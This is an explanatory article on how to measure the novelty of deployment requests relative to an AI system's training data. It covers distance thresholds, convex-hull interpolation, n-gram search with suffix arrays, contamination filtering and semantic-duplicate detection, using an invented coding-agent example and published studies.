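# Measuring How New Deployment Situations Are Relative to Training Data

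## Deciding what counts as a new situation

After training, an AI system receives requests and operates in surroundings that may differ from its training data. Measuring how new these are means comparing them with the training data, one at a time or as a whole. Developers care about this comparison because a test result only describes a system's behaviour on inputs like those in the test. But "new" has several meanings, and people who argue about whether AI systems go beyond their training data often use it differently. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, attributes much of the confusion in that debate to the lack of a shared terminology.

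Suppose a company has logged 10,000 requests to a coding agent, a language model that reads a software repository, edits files and runs commands. (The company, the agent and all their numbers are invented.) In one request, an engineer asks for a database migration that splits the customer table in two, copies the old records across while the online shop stays open, and can be undone. The training data almost certainly contain many examples of each of these three parts. It is much less certain whether they contain an example that combines all three, and whether that should matter.

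### Training data, distributions and shift

Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then adjusts them further on smaller, more selective data, such as model conversations, human ratings of answers or, for a coding agent, practice tasks where a program checks the result. A migration guide in the pretraining text and a practice task that required a migration affect the model differently, so anyone who asks whether a request resembles "the training data" has to state which data. The reference set is the training data used to judge novelty, which may be the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data or both. The deployment sample is a set of real requests or situations recorded in use, here the 10,000 in the log.

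A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible input. The training distribution is the process that produced the training items, including the writers' habits and the developer's filters. Nobody can write this distribution down, and the training data are only a finite sample from it, so an input can be absent from the data and still be typical of the distribution. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have non-zero probability. For text, this set has no clear boundary because almost any string of words might appear on some web page, so in practice "outside the support" tends to mean "very rare".

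Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. Suppose migrations made up 1% of the agent's practice tasks and make up 20% of the logged requests (invented figures again). The distribution has shifted a good deal, though the agent may have seen requests like all of these before. An individual input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if the training distribution would produce it rarely or never. The OOD label means little without the measure used to assign it.

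Most of the measures start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to an input so that similar inputs get similar lists. The numbers serve as coordinates, so each request is a point in a space of several hundred dimensions or more, and the distance between two points is used to estimate how much the requests differ in content. Cosine similarity, the most common way to compare embeddings, measures how closely two of them point in the same direction. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Which inputs count as similar depends on the network. One that groups texts by topic will place two database migrations close together even if one is safe and the other destroys records.

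### Four senses of "new"

A request is new in the weakest sense if its exact wording appears nowhere in the reference set. Nearly every request longer than a sentence or two meets this standard. The migration request includes the company's own column names, so it would count as new even if the engineer had copied the rest from a tutorial.

On a stricter reading, the request is new only if no training item poses the same problem in other words. A forum answer about splitting a table of users in a different database product might qualify as the same problem, because a model that has learned that answer could handle the customer table too. People will disagree about individual cases, such as whether an example with a thousand records and no live traffic poses the same problem as a shop that has to stay open. A similarity formula can't settle these disagreements, because the answer depends on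 which features matter for the task.

A request can also be new in the sense of being improbable, meaning that the training distribution was unlikely to produce it, whether or not the sample happens to include it. A routine request to add a column may have no match in the data by chance, even though the distribution often produces such requests. Conversely, a bizarre request may appear in the data because one person once posted it to a forum. Density scores, which estimate how thickly the training data lie around a point, are meant to measure this kind of newness.

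A request can also need behaviour that no training example shows. How unusual the input looks is a poor guide to this. A migration request in rhyming Basque is a very odd input, but it calls for the standard steps. A plainly worded request may resemble hundreds of others and still require an order of operations that nobody has demonstrated, because of some quirk of the repository. The same problem arises in robotics when a familiar-looking scene calls for an unfamiliar movement.

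*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) defines two terms that help describe the customer table, whose parts are familiar. An input is out-of-support when it lies beyond anything the training distribution covers, and out-of-combination when training included each of its parts but never the parts together. In the paper's cannon example, the recorded test shots have velocities between 30 and 60, and hitting the target takes 65. For a model that maps velocity directly to a trajectory, 65 is out-of-support. The shot can also be described as a known shot at 60 plus a shift of 5. Shifts of that size occur between recorded shots throughout the training data, so under this description only the combination is new.

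The cannon and the shot are the same in both descriptions, which suggests that a situation may not have one fixed classification. Ousherovitch and Wang say that their method works in domains whose tasks are related in a regular way, and they do not offer it as a general solution. In the migration case, "familiar parts, new combination" presupposes that someone has listed the parts. If the list includes "splitting a table on a live system" as one item, the situation looks much less new.

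### A working definition

To measure anything, one needs a rule that returns yes or no for each request. The usual rule works by distance. Let R be the reference set, let φ(x) be the representation of a request x (its raw text, say, or its embedding), and let D be a distance between two representations. The distance from x to the training data is then the distance to the closest training item:

d(x, R) = the minimum of D(φ(x), φ(r)) over all items r in R

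A request x is new when d(x, R) exceeds a threshold τ. The novelty rate is the share of the deployment sample that is new. Exact matching is a special case, in which D is 0 for identical texts and 1 for all others. With embeddings, D is often 1 minus the cosine similarity, so at τ = 0.1 a request is new when its best match has a similarity below 0.9.

This rule detects new wording and, with a good embedding, new meaning. It also roughly indicates improbability, since points far from all training items tend to lie where the training distribution has low density. It cannot detect new behaviour unless the representation includes the actions the task requires.

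Whether a situation counts as new depends on four choices: the unit of comparison (what counts as a single situation), the reference set, the representation and the threshold. The following rates are invented, but every row uses the same log of 10,000 requests.

| Unit of comparison | Reference set | Representation | New when | Novelty rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Exact text | No identical text exists | 96% |
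| Request | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Embedding | Best similarity is below 0.8 | 9% |
| Request | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Embedding | Best similarity is below 0.9 | 31% |
| Request | Fine-tuning data only | Embedding | Best similarity is below 0.9 | 52% |
| Request plus repository | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Embedding | Best similarity is below 0.9 | 74% |

Adding items to the reference set can bring the closest match nearer but never push it farther away, so the novelty rate falls or stays the same. Loosening the threshold for a match has the same effect. Changing the unit of comparison has no guaranteed effect, but a larger unit usually leaves more room for differences. For an agent, the unit might be a word sequence, a request or a whole task. It might also be a state, meaning what the agent faces at one step (its current observation and the history so far),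 or a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one task. For example, a migration can be an ordinary request but pass through a very unusual state at step 40, after a copy has failed halfway.

The choice of representation can reverse a result. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. The network handled nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. The number 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, about as close to the training data as a whole number can get, but it is separated from all the training data in a representation that records whether a number is odd.

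The threshold τ has no natural value, because a similarity of 0.9 under one embedding network may correspond to 0.7 under another. The sensible way to set it is to have people judge whether some pairs of requests pose the same problem, then choose the τ that best separates the pairs they judge the same from those they judge different. Readers can learn very little from a novelty rate reported without the threshold and the other three choices.

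### Inside or outside the convex hull

A rival definition does without a threshold, which is a large part of its appeal. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. In the plane, it is the shape that a rubber band makes around a set of pins. A point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if it is a weighted average of them:

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N, where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1

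On the geometric definition, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the hull of its training points or on the edge, and extrapolates when the input lies outside. One can check this without constructing the hull, as Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, explain. A linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, searches for suitable weights, and if none exist the point is outside. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of an "interpolation regime" when a model fits its training data without error. That is a separate use of the word.)

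In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) gave strong reasons to doubt that the definition can distinguish one situation from another when the data have many dimensions. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) still use it in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, as one of three criteria for tasks on which, they argue, language models must fail.

Their argument starts from a theorem that they take from a 1988 paper on random points. Draw N points uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, then draw one more. In the version they give, as d grows without limit, the probability that the extra point lies in the hull of the others tends to

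1 if N > 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N < 2^(d/2)/d

For d = 100 the dividing line is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points. Even a small greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels, has far more dimensions than that, at 784. A simpler example shows why the numbers grow so quickly. A square that covers the middle third of each side of a larger square takes up 1/9 of its area, and a cube built the same way takes up 1/27 of the volume. Each further dimension divides the share by three.

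The theorem as stated is wrong in one respect: its threshold of roughly 2^(d/2) points is too low for interpolation. That is about the sample size up to which all the points are still corners of their own hull. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) calculates the average share of the ball that the hull fills, which equals the chance that a new uniform point lands in it. To keep that chance at e^(−x) as d grows, N has to grow like (d/2x)^(d/2). For an even chance, x ≈ 0.69, and with d = 100 the formula gives roughly 10^93 points, so 11 trillion would be far too few to make interpolation likely. The error makes the conclusion of Balestriero and colleagues look weaker than it is.

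### Curved surfaces and flat spaces

One objection is that photographs do not fill the space of all possible pixel patterns, most of which look like static. They are thought to lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. The manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a point on it. If only that number matters, interpolation may be common after all.

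Balestriero and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They first sampled points from a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, and let the curve bend through more and more dimensions. The number of points needed for a given chance of interpolation still rose exponentially. They then sampled from a flat four-dimensional space placed inside larger and larger surrounding spaces, and the number stayed the same. The number of points needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, even when the data lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension.

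An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates the reason with a circle, which is a one-dimensional curve in a two-dimensional plane. The hull of any number of points on the circle is a polygon. Its sides cut across the inside of the circle, so another random point on the circle almost never falls within the polygon. With a million points, the gap between polygon and circle is tiny, but almost every new point is still an "extrapolation".

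The results were similar for real images. The team used MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs), and varied the number of dimensions by cropping the images to central patches or shrinking them. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as the number of dimensions increased, and became negligible well before the full image size. The team also tried embeddings of 512 numbers, since a network might arrange images in a way that makes interpolation possible. They picked 10, 20 or 30 dimensions at random from each embedding. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull, in that order.

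| Images | Random projection | Untrained network | Network trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (50,000 for training) | 83, 12, 0 | 94, 21, 0 | 95, 52, 14 |
| CIFAR (50,000 for training) | 89, 41, 15 | 88, 23, 0 | 92, 21, 0 |
| ImageNet (1 million for training) | 81, 48, 22 | 91, 30, 3 | 90, 26, 1 |

At 10 dimensions most test images are inside. At 30, a small fraction of the full embedding, hardly any are.

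These figures do not follow from the theorem, which describes a limit for a uniform ball. At d = 30, its dividing line is only about 1,100 points. Every training set in the table is far larger, so the theorem, taken literally, implies that interpolation is nearly certain, whereas the experiment found rates between 0 and 22%. The formula from Bonnet and colleagues is closer, giving well under 1% for both sizes of training set, but it does not match the measured rates of 14, 15 and 22%. Embeddings of photographs are not uniform balls, so the experiments have to support the claim by themselves, and they do. Even for bell-curve (Gaussian) data in a few dimensions, the number of points needed rises quickly. In a blog post that reproduces the simulations under the paper's own title, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), the chance of interpolation reaches 50% at about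 10 points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven.

With embeddings of several hundred dimensions, practically all of the coding agent's 10,000 requests would lie outside the hull, including the trivial ones. The novelty rate would be about 100% for every deployment sample, which would make it useless.

Kimuya and colleagues use as their test case an electrical circuit whose behaviour departs from the textbook version of Ohm's law. They place it outside the hull of the training data because ordinary training text under-represents its physics, but under-representation only shows that the circuit is improbable. Being outside the hull also cannot explain why a model fails on the circuit if the many requests it handles well lie outside too.

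### What is left of interpolation

Some replies keep the hull but measure how far outside it a point lies, not just whether it lies outside. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) computed the nearest point of the training hull for each CIFAR-10 test image. All the test images lay outside the hull. The farthest was about 3,500 units away, while the hull is 13,621 units across and two training images are 4,838 units apart on average. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation within a model's scope, and distinguishes it from extrapolation beyond that scope, such as using a classifier trained on shoes to find tumours in liver scans. The distinction is sensible, but it requires someone to choose a limit for "moderate" extrapolation.

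Engineers use the same idea when they let an optimiser search for the best input to a learned model. The optimiser tends to pick inputs where the model is badly wrong, so they confine it to a "validity domain" near the data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) reviews the options, which include the convex hull of the data and an enlarged hull that adds everything within a radius ε of it. The paper cites the result of Balestriero and colleagues as a reason why the plain hull may be too strict. The enlarged hull fixes this, but the user must choose ε, which again means setting a threshold.

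Enlarging the hull doesn't remove the empty space inside it. The point halfway between the embeddings of a cake recipe and a database migration is well within the hull but resembles no request anyone has made. Barbiero and colleagues generally defend the hull as a tool, but they concede that a model may do better on a point just outside it than on one in a sparse region inside it. They add that the hull test becomes useless once there are more dimensions than training points.

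The most informative reply was *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022). Bonnasse-Gahot studied the last hidden layer of small networks that classify MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. This layer represents each image by 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses these numbers into fewer and then reconstructs them, and fed the reconstructions back to the classifier. Compressing to 8 numbers, sometimes only 4, preserved the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all the test images lay inside the training hull in those few coordinates.

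Yousefzadeh found every test image outside the hull, even in a 64-dimensional layer of a trained network, and saw no sign of a space in which the task becomes interpolation. This seems to contradict the autoencoder result only because the two measured different things. Yousefzadeh used the layer's coordinates unchanged, so straight lines between points on a curved surface cut across it. The autoencoder can flatten the surface first, as one might flatten a circle into a strip. Freeborn seems right that most predictions are extrapolation by the hull and close to interpolation on the manifold.

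Bonnasse-Gahot also compared the two definitions. With a passage of 16 numbers, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull, which made it possible to test whether being inside the hull or being close to the nearest training image better predicted a correct classification. Closeness was clearly the better predictor. Being inside the hull helped in some set-ups but not in others, while being close helped much more consistently, with some exceptions among the networks that performed worst. These were small image classifiers, so applying the result to a coding agent would require further evidence. Still, the result favours a definition by neighbourhoods, in which the familiar region is the union of small balls around every training item. With balls of radius τ, this is the same as the working definition.

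*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) also treats extrapolation in language models as a matter of degree, measured by the distance δ between a test sequence and the training support. Interpolation is the case δ = 0. The paper considers the worst result a perfectly trained model could give within distance δ, which stays the same or gets worse as δ increases.

"Interpolation" is still a useful word in two cases. The first is when there are only a few quantities, each with a name and units, such as the velocity of a cannon shot. It is then easy to check whether a new value lies between the recorded ones, and lying between them usually means something. The second is as shorthand for "within τ of a training item", as long as the writer states τ and the representation. For the customer table, one could then report that its size lies between the smallest and largest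 in the practice tasks, and that the closest known request has a similarity of 0.87. The engineer would learn nothing more from being told that the agent is or is not "merely interpolating".

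## Searching the training data for matching text

The simplest way to measure novelty is to check whether a request's words already occur in the training data. This requires only the data and a way to search them, not an embedding network. Developers mostly run such searches to find test items in the training data, a problem called contamination, and then delete the matching training documents. To measure novelty, they can search for logged requests instead and count those with no match.

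Long requests rarely recur word for word, so the search matches shorter pieces called n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model divides text into. "Split the customer table" is a 4-gram that contains three 2-grams, or bigrams.

### From a request to a verdict

The first step is to remove differences that should not affect matching, such as capitalization, extra spaces and curly quotation marks. Some material needs more preparation. In *daVinci-Prover* (2026), a report on training a model to write computer-checked proofs, the developers strip the comments and the proof from each theorem and replace its name with a neutral label, so that a copied theorem still matches if it has been renamed.

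*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a translated training corpus, describes the usual order for contamination checks. The software cuts each benchmark (a standard set of test items) into n-grams and stores them in an index, then cuts every training document the same way and looks up its n-grams. Because a benchmark is small, one pass through the training data is enough. Deployment requests keep arriving, so it makes more sense to index the training data once and look up each request as it arrives.

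Finally, the search needs a rule for how much overlap counts as a match. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words for GPT-3 in 2020 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4 in 2023. Some later papers also use 13. *Tmax* (2026), which studies agents that work in a command line much as the invented coding agent does, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens of its description also occur in a benchmark task. It found no such overlap in its own data. In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) drop training items that share 13 words, or a whole sentence of at least six words, with a benchmark. Others now score the overlap. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team searches for shared sequences of 8 tokens, extends each match as far as it goes, gives rare sequences more weight than common ones, and requires a closer match for short items. The team deletes documents that score 0.85 or higher,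 which made up at most 0.026% of the documents in any of its datasets.

A rule can also depend on the share of an item that matches. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, take every 50-character string in a test item that starts at a new word, and calculate

η = strings that occur in the corpus / all strings taken from the item

They call an item clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

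The choice between "any shared sequence" and "most of the text" can greatly change how many requests in a log count as new. Engineers paste error messages and licence headers into their requests, and one pasted header is enough for a match under the first rule. Of the coding agent's 10,000 requests, 61% might share no 13-word sequence with the training data, while 94% might fall below the second rule's 80% threshold (both figures are invented).

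### Looking up a phrase among trillions of words

A suffix array lets software count a phrase's occurrences without reading through the whole corpus each time, which would take far too long. A suffix is all the text from a given position to the end, so a corpus of N tokens has N suffixes. The array sorts the suffixes alphabetically and lists their starting positions. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, as the words beginning with "data" are in a dictionary. The software finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, and their positions in the list give the count. Finding each one in a list of 5 trillion entries takes about 42 halvings.

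In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built such arrays for public corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting the occurrences of a phrase of any length took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) introduced Rusty-DAWG, which is faster in principle but takes more space. It stores the corpus as a network of states and moves through it one token at a time, tracking the longest phrase matched so far. The search time depends only on the length of the text being checked, but the index needs 29 bytes per token. Infini-gram mini takes less space but is slower. Xu and colleagues compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, which let them cover 46 terabytes, but a long query can take 25 seconds. Building an index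 still takes a lot of computation. For *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours to index Dolma 3, the 6-trillion-token pretraining corpus of the OLMo 3 models. All of these methods require access to the training data, and people without it have to rely on indirect tests of the model.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses an index of this kind to search the training data for text in answers from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models. The chat window highlights passages that occur word for word in the training data, and a panel lists up to ten documents containing each passage. Brighter highlights indicate more relevant documents, and users can click to see the surrounding text. The search covers 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning data, and takes about 4.5 seconds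 for an average answer. To keep the screen readable, OLMoTrace shows only the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, so text without a highlight may also occur in the data. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

### The n-novelty curve and the longest match

The n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. The n-novelty curve plots this share for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A related measure, the longest matching suffix, is the length of the longest sequence that ends at a given word and occurs in the corpus.

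Suppose the corpus consists of three sentences: "how to split the customer list", "lock the customer table while the backup runs" and "the shop stays open on Sunday". The request is "split the customer table while the shop stays open".

| Word | split | the | customer | table | while | the | shop | stays | open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest match ending here | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

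At "table" the match length stays at 3, because the corpus contains "the customer table" but not "split the customer table". At "shop" it drops to 2, because no sentence contains "while the shop". The mean match length is 3 and the maximum is 5. An n-gram is new exactly when the longest match at its last word is shorter than n, so the whole curve can be computed from this row.

| n | n-grams in the request | New n-grams | n-novelty |
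|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Every two-word sequence in these nine words appears in the training data, but no six-word sequence does, so the percentage of n-grams found there can't be interpreted without knowing n.

The curve rises with sequence length for any corpus. It can never fall, because when a sequence occurs in the corpus, so do all its shorter parts. It rises because the number of possible sequences soon exceeds what any collection of text can contain. If a writer had four plausible choices for each word, there would be 4²², or about 18 trillion, plausible sequences of 22 words, and a corpus of 5 trillion words can contain fewer than a third of them. Merrill and colleagues made a similar calculation from the measured predictability of English and concluded that nearly all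 sequences of 23 tokens or more should be new in text that has no copies in the corpus.

Whether a task's text appears in the training data may have little to do with the skill the task requires. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for test sums in a model family's public fine-tuning data. The search found 76 of 98 sums with two-digit numbers, one of 98 with four-digit numbers, and none of 98 with six-digit numbers, although the method for adding the numbers is the same in each case.

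Short texts have the opposite problem, and the size of the corpus matters a lot for them. Barmina and colleagues searched for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. They found 826 of them (41%) in full in Dolma 3 and 358 (18%) in the Common Pile, which is less than a tenth of the size.

### How new is generated text?

Researchers developed these curves to find out whether language models copy. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) introduced RAVEN, a set of novelty tests, and applied it to GPT-2 and three smaller models. Because people also repeat common phrases, the team compared the models' output with human text from the same source that the models had not trained on. For the models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2 to 3% of generated two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word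 sequences, 17 to 22% were new, compared with 31% in the human text. For sequences longer than six words, a larger share was new in the models' text than in the human text. Even so, GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words.

Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison with the Pythia models and their training corpus, the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens. They could not use text held out from the Pile as the human baseline, because a quarter of the held-out documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training set and 2.4% were in it whole. They instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cut-off date.

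| n (tokens) | New in later human text | New in text from the largest Pythia model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 10 | 98% | 93% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% |

Here the model's text contains more new short sequences than human text but fewer new long ones, the reverse of the RAVEN result. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the scale of the models and data may explain the difference. Consistent with this, the average longest match grew from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest. The way a model picks each token matters even more. When the largest model always chose the most likely next token, the share of new 10-token sequences fell from 93% to 69%.

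The human column is more useful for deployment, since people write most chat requests. It suggests that about 5% of the 2-grams and about 98% of the 10-grams in recent text on ordinary subjects are new. A novelty rate for a log of requests needs to be compared with a baseline like this, from text whose history is known.

Later studies found that how much models copy depends on conditions such as the prompt. Barmina and colleagues tested three newer models, including OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters. The longest match in an answer averaged 13 to 18 tokens when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, and 25 to 32 when it was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models reproduced at least as much training text as with those openings in three of the four combinations of model and corpus. Most of that text was licences, code and templates.

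Text can also be new without being good. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers judge expressions from human and generated fiction. Expressions with higher n-gram novelty were more likely to be judged creative, but about 91% of those in the top quarter for novelty were not, and some of these were nonsense.

### False matches and missed matches

If the sequences being compared are too short, nearly everything matches. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a filter against attacks on language models, first compared sequences of four characters. This removed 92 to 96% of the candidate training rows, so the paper switched to sequences of three words.

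Boilerplate causes false matches even at n = 13. *CIDR* (2026) presents a collection of industrial source code, from which the developers removed every file that shared 13 tokens with a benchmark solution. They removed 907 of 404,720 files, even though they judged most of the matches to be common idioms. A standard way to divide a list in PHP caused 380 of the files to match a single task. Removing them all is reasonable when the aim is a clean test, since losing a few hundred files barely affects the collection. When the aim is to measure novelty, the rule for counting a match should be stricter, because a false match makes a new request count as familiar.

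Longer sequences, minimum lengths and extra weight for rare words all help reduce accidental matches. Matches can also be filtered by probability. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) identifies those that had less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, given the size of the corpus. Strict rules can make false matches rare. Among the test items that Xu and colleagues labelled dirty, a language model classified only 1 to 3% as accidental matches, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

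Missed matches are harder to fix. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that an exact count is a minimum, because the search misses any copy with a different quotation mark or line break. A count of zero may even mean that the search failed. The paper's remedy is to start each batch by searching for the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice*, which the corpus is certain to contain, and to stop if the count is zero.

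When exact search misses the source of a code fragment, the usual reason is a renamed variable. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many files share. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, replaced some of the repeated names in code fragments with random strings, then used OLMoTrace's method to look for the original among 100,000 files. For fragments of 60 tokens, the search scored 44%, where 100% means that the true source always came first. Their own method, which picks 100 candidates by embedding and then compares sets of short character sequences, scored about 90%. With fragments of only 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, exact search did better.

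Normalisation can undo some renaming, but it cannot match the customer-table request to a French tutorial, or to a forum answer that describes the same migration in other words. The K2 Team says in *K2-Horizon* that its search will not find paraphrased or translated test items, and in general these rules catch few training items that pose the same problem in different words. The lack of a match also does not show that a model could not have learned the text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models completed passages word for word, even though the passages had never appeared verbatim in their training data.

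## Finding training examples that pose the same problem in other words

A semantic duplicate of a request is a training item that poses the same problem in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, a French tutorial on the customer-table migration would be a semantic duplicate of the engineer's request. To find semantic duplicates, researchers use embeddings to retrieve the training texts most similar to each request, then have a person or a language model judge whether each text poses the same problem as the request.

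### Retrieving and judging

The embedding network processes each training text and each request once, turning it into a list of numbers. Software then computes the cosine similarity of each request to every training text and keeps the most similar, say the top 100. Comparing two lists of numbers takes almost no time, which is essential because 10,000 requests and 350 million training texts make 3.5 trillion pairs. Keeping 100 matches per request leaves a million pairs for the judge to read.

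The judge needs a rule for partial matches. A text that explains how to split any table on a live system should count as a duplicate of the customer-table request, because it covers everything the engineer asked for and more. A text that only covers copying the old records should not count. A text about a different task that requires the same steps, such as moving a phone company's subscribers to new accounts without cutting off calls, is harder to classify.

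### Duplicates in the OLMo 3 training data

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched OLMo 3's published training data in this way. They embedded about 250 GB of text, consisting of a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data used to fine-tune the model to follow instructions. They mainly looked for duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, MBPP (257 short Python tasks for beginners) and CodeForces (468 competition problems). For each problem, they took the 100 most similar texts from each of five training datasets and had language models judge the pairs.

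Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, and so did more than three-quarters of the CodeForces problems. Hard CodeForces problems had duplicates about as often as easy ones.

When the judge checks only the closest match, it finds a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems, so 72% count as new. When it checks further down the list, less than a quarter count as new. Checking more matches can only raise the share with duplicates, because one duplicate anywhere in the list is enough. The closest match often isn't sufficient because an embedding reflects a text's story and format as well as the problem it poses. The closest match to a problem about two players eating cakes may be another cake game with a different solution, while a text that needs the same algorithm but has a different story may rank 60th. For MBPP, whose problems are short and common, the closest match is a duplicate in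 90% of cases.

Pairs with higher similarity were more likely to be duplicates. Across 128,408 judged pairs, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60 to 85% above 0.8. The second stage is necessary because many of even the most similar pairs posed different problems.

The team also sorted confirmed duplicates by how they differed from the test problem.

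| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Different programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Different human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem statement, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The headline share of CodeForces problems with a duplicate depends heavily on the last row, because the final judge had to accept any training text that gave significant insight into a major part of the solution. Only the first four rows, which make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs, clearly meet the much stricter standard of posing the same problem in other words. A stricter judge would probably find duplicates for fewer CodeForces problems.

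A duplicate can also contain a wrong answer. One MBPP task asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and the search matched it to a short function apparently written in C. That function multiplies by "4/3", which C evaluates as 1 because both numbers are integers, so it returns the wrong volume. A model that copied it would fail the test.

### How reliable the judge was

The language model Gemini 3 Flash labelled an initial set of pairs, and the team trained two smaller models on those labels to judge the rest with less compute. Another grader checked selected matches.

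To test Gemini, people labelled a small set of pairs and Gemini labelled each pair ten times. On CodeForces, it correctly rejected every unrelated pair but missed 30% of the pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. On MBPP, it missed 16.5% of such pairs and accepted 4.5% of the unrelated ones. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that these errors make their duplicate counts too low. This is doubtful for MBPP, because unrelated pairs are far more common than duplicates, so even a small rate of false alarms can add more pairs than the misses remove. The main MBPP result probably still holds, because when the team sampled 100 pairs per problem from the most similar 0.1%, Gemini accepted 40 on average, far more than false alarms would produce.

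The CodeForces result is less certain. In a test against held-out labels, the smaller model found 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly accepted 3 of 384 other pairs. But the search produced up to 500 pairs per problem, and at that error rate about four of them would be false duplicates. The team confirmed 1,150 pairs, or about 2.5 per problem. The reported share of CodeForces problems with a duplicate therefore depends on how reliably the final check removed false ones.

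The same arithmetic applies when this method is used on a deployment log. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 0.8% of unrelated pairs and checks 100 pairs per request. If its errors are independent, it will find a "duplicate" for more than half of the requests that have none, so the measured novelty rate will be far too low.

### What decontamination leaves behind

The developers of OLMo 3 had already filtered test items out of the training data before Spiesberger and colleagues searched it, so every duplicate the team found had passed the filter. The filter examined a text more closely only if it shared a sequence of 13 tokens with a test item. The team also surveyed nine model releases and found that every method described in detail compared wording. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for meaning, and it didn't explain how the check worked.

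Stricter word matching would not have helped much. Only 15% of the confirmed CodeForces duplicates and 2% of the MBPP duplicates were close to verbatim, so any filter that looks for long shared passages would have missed most of the rest.

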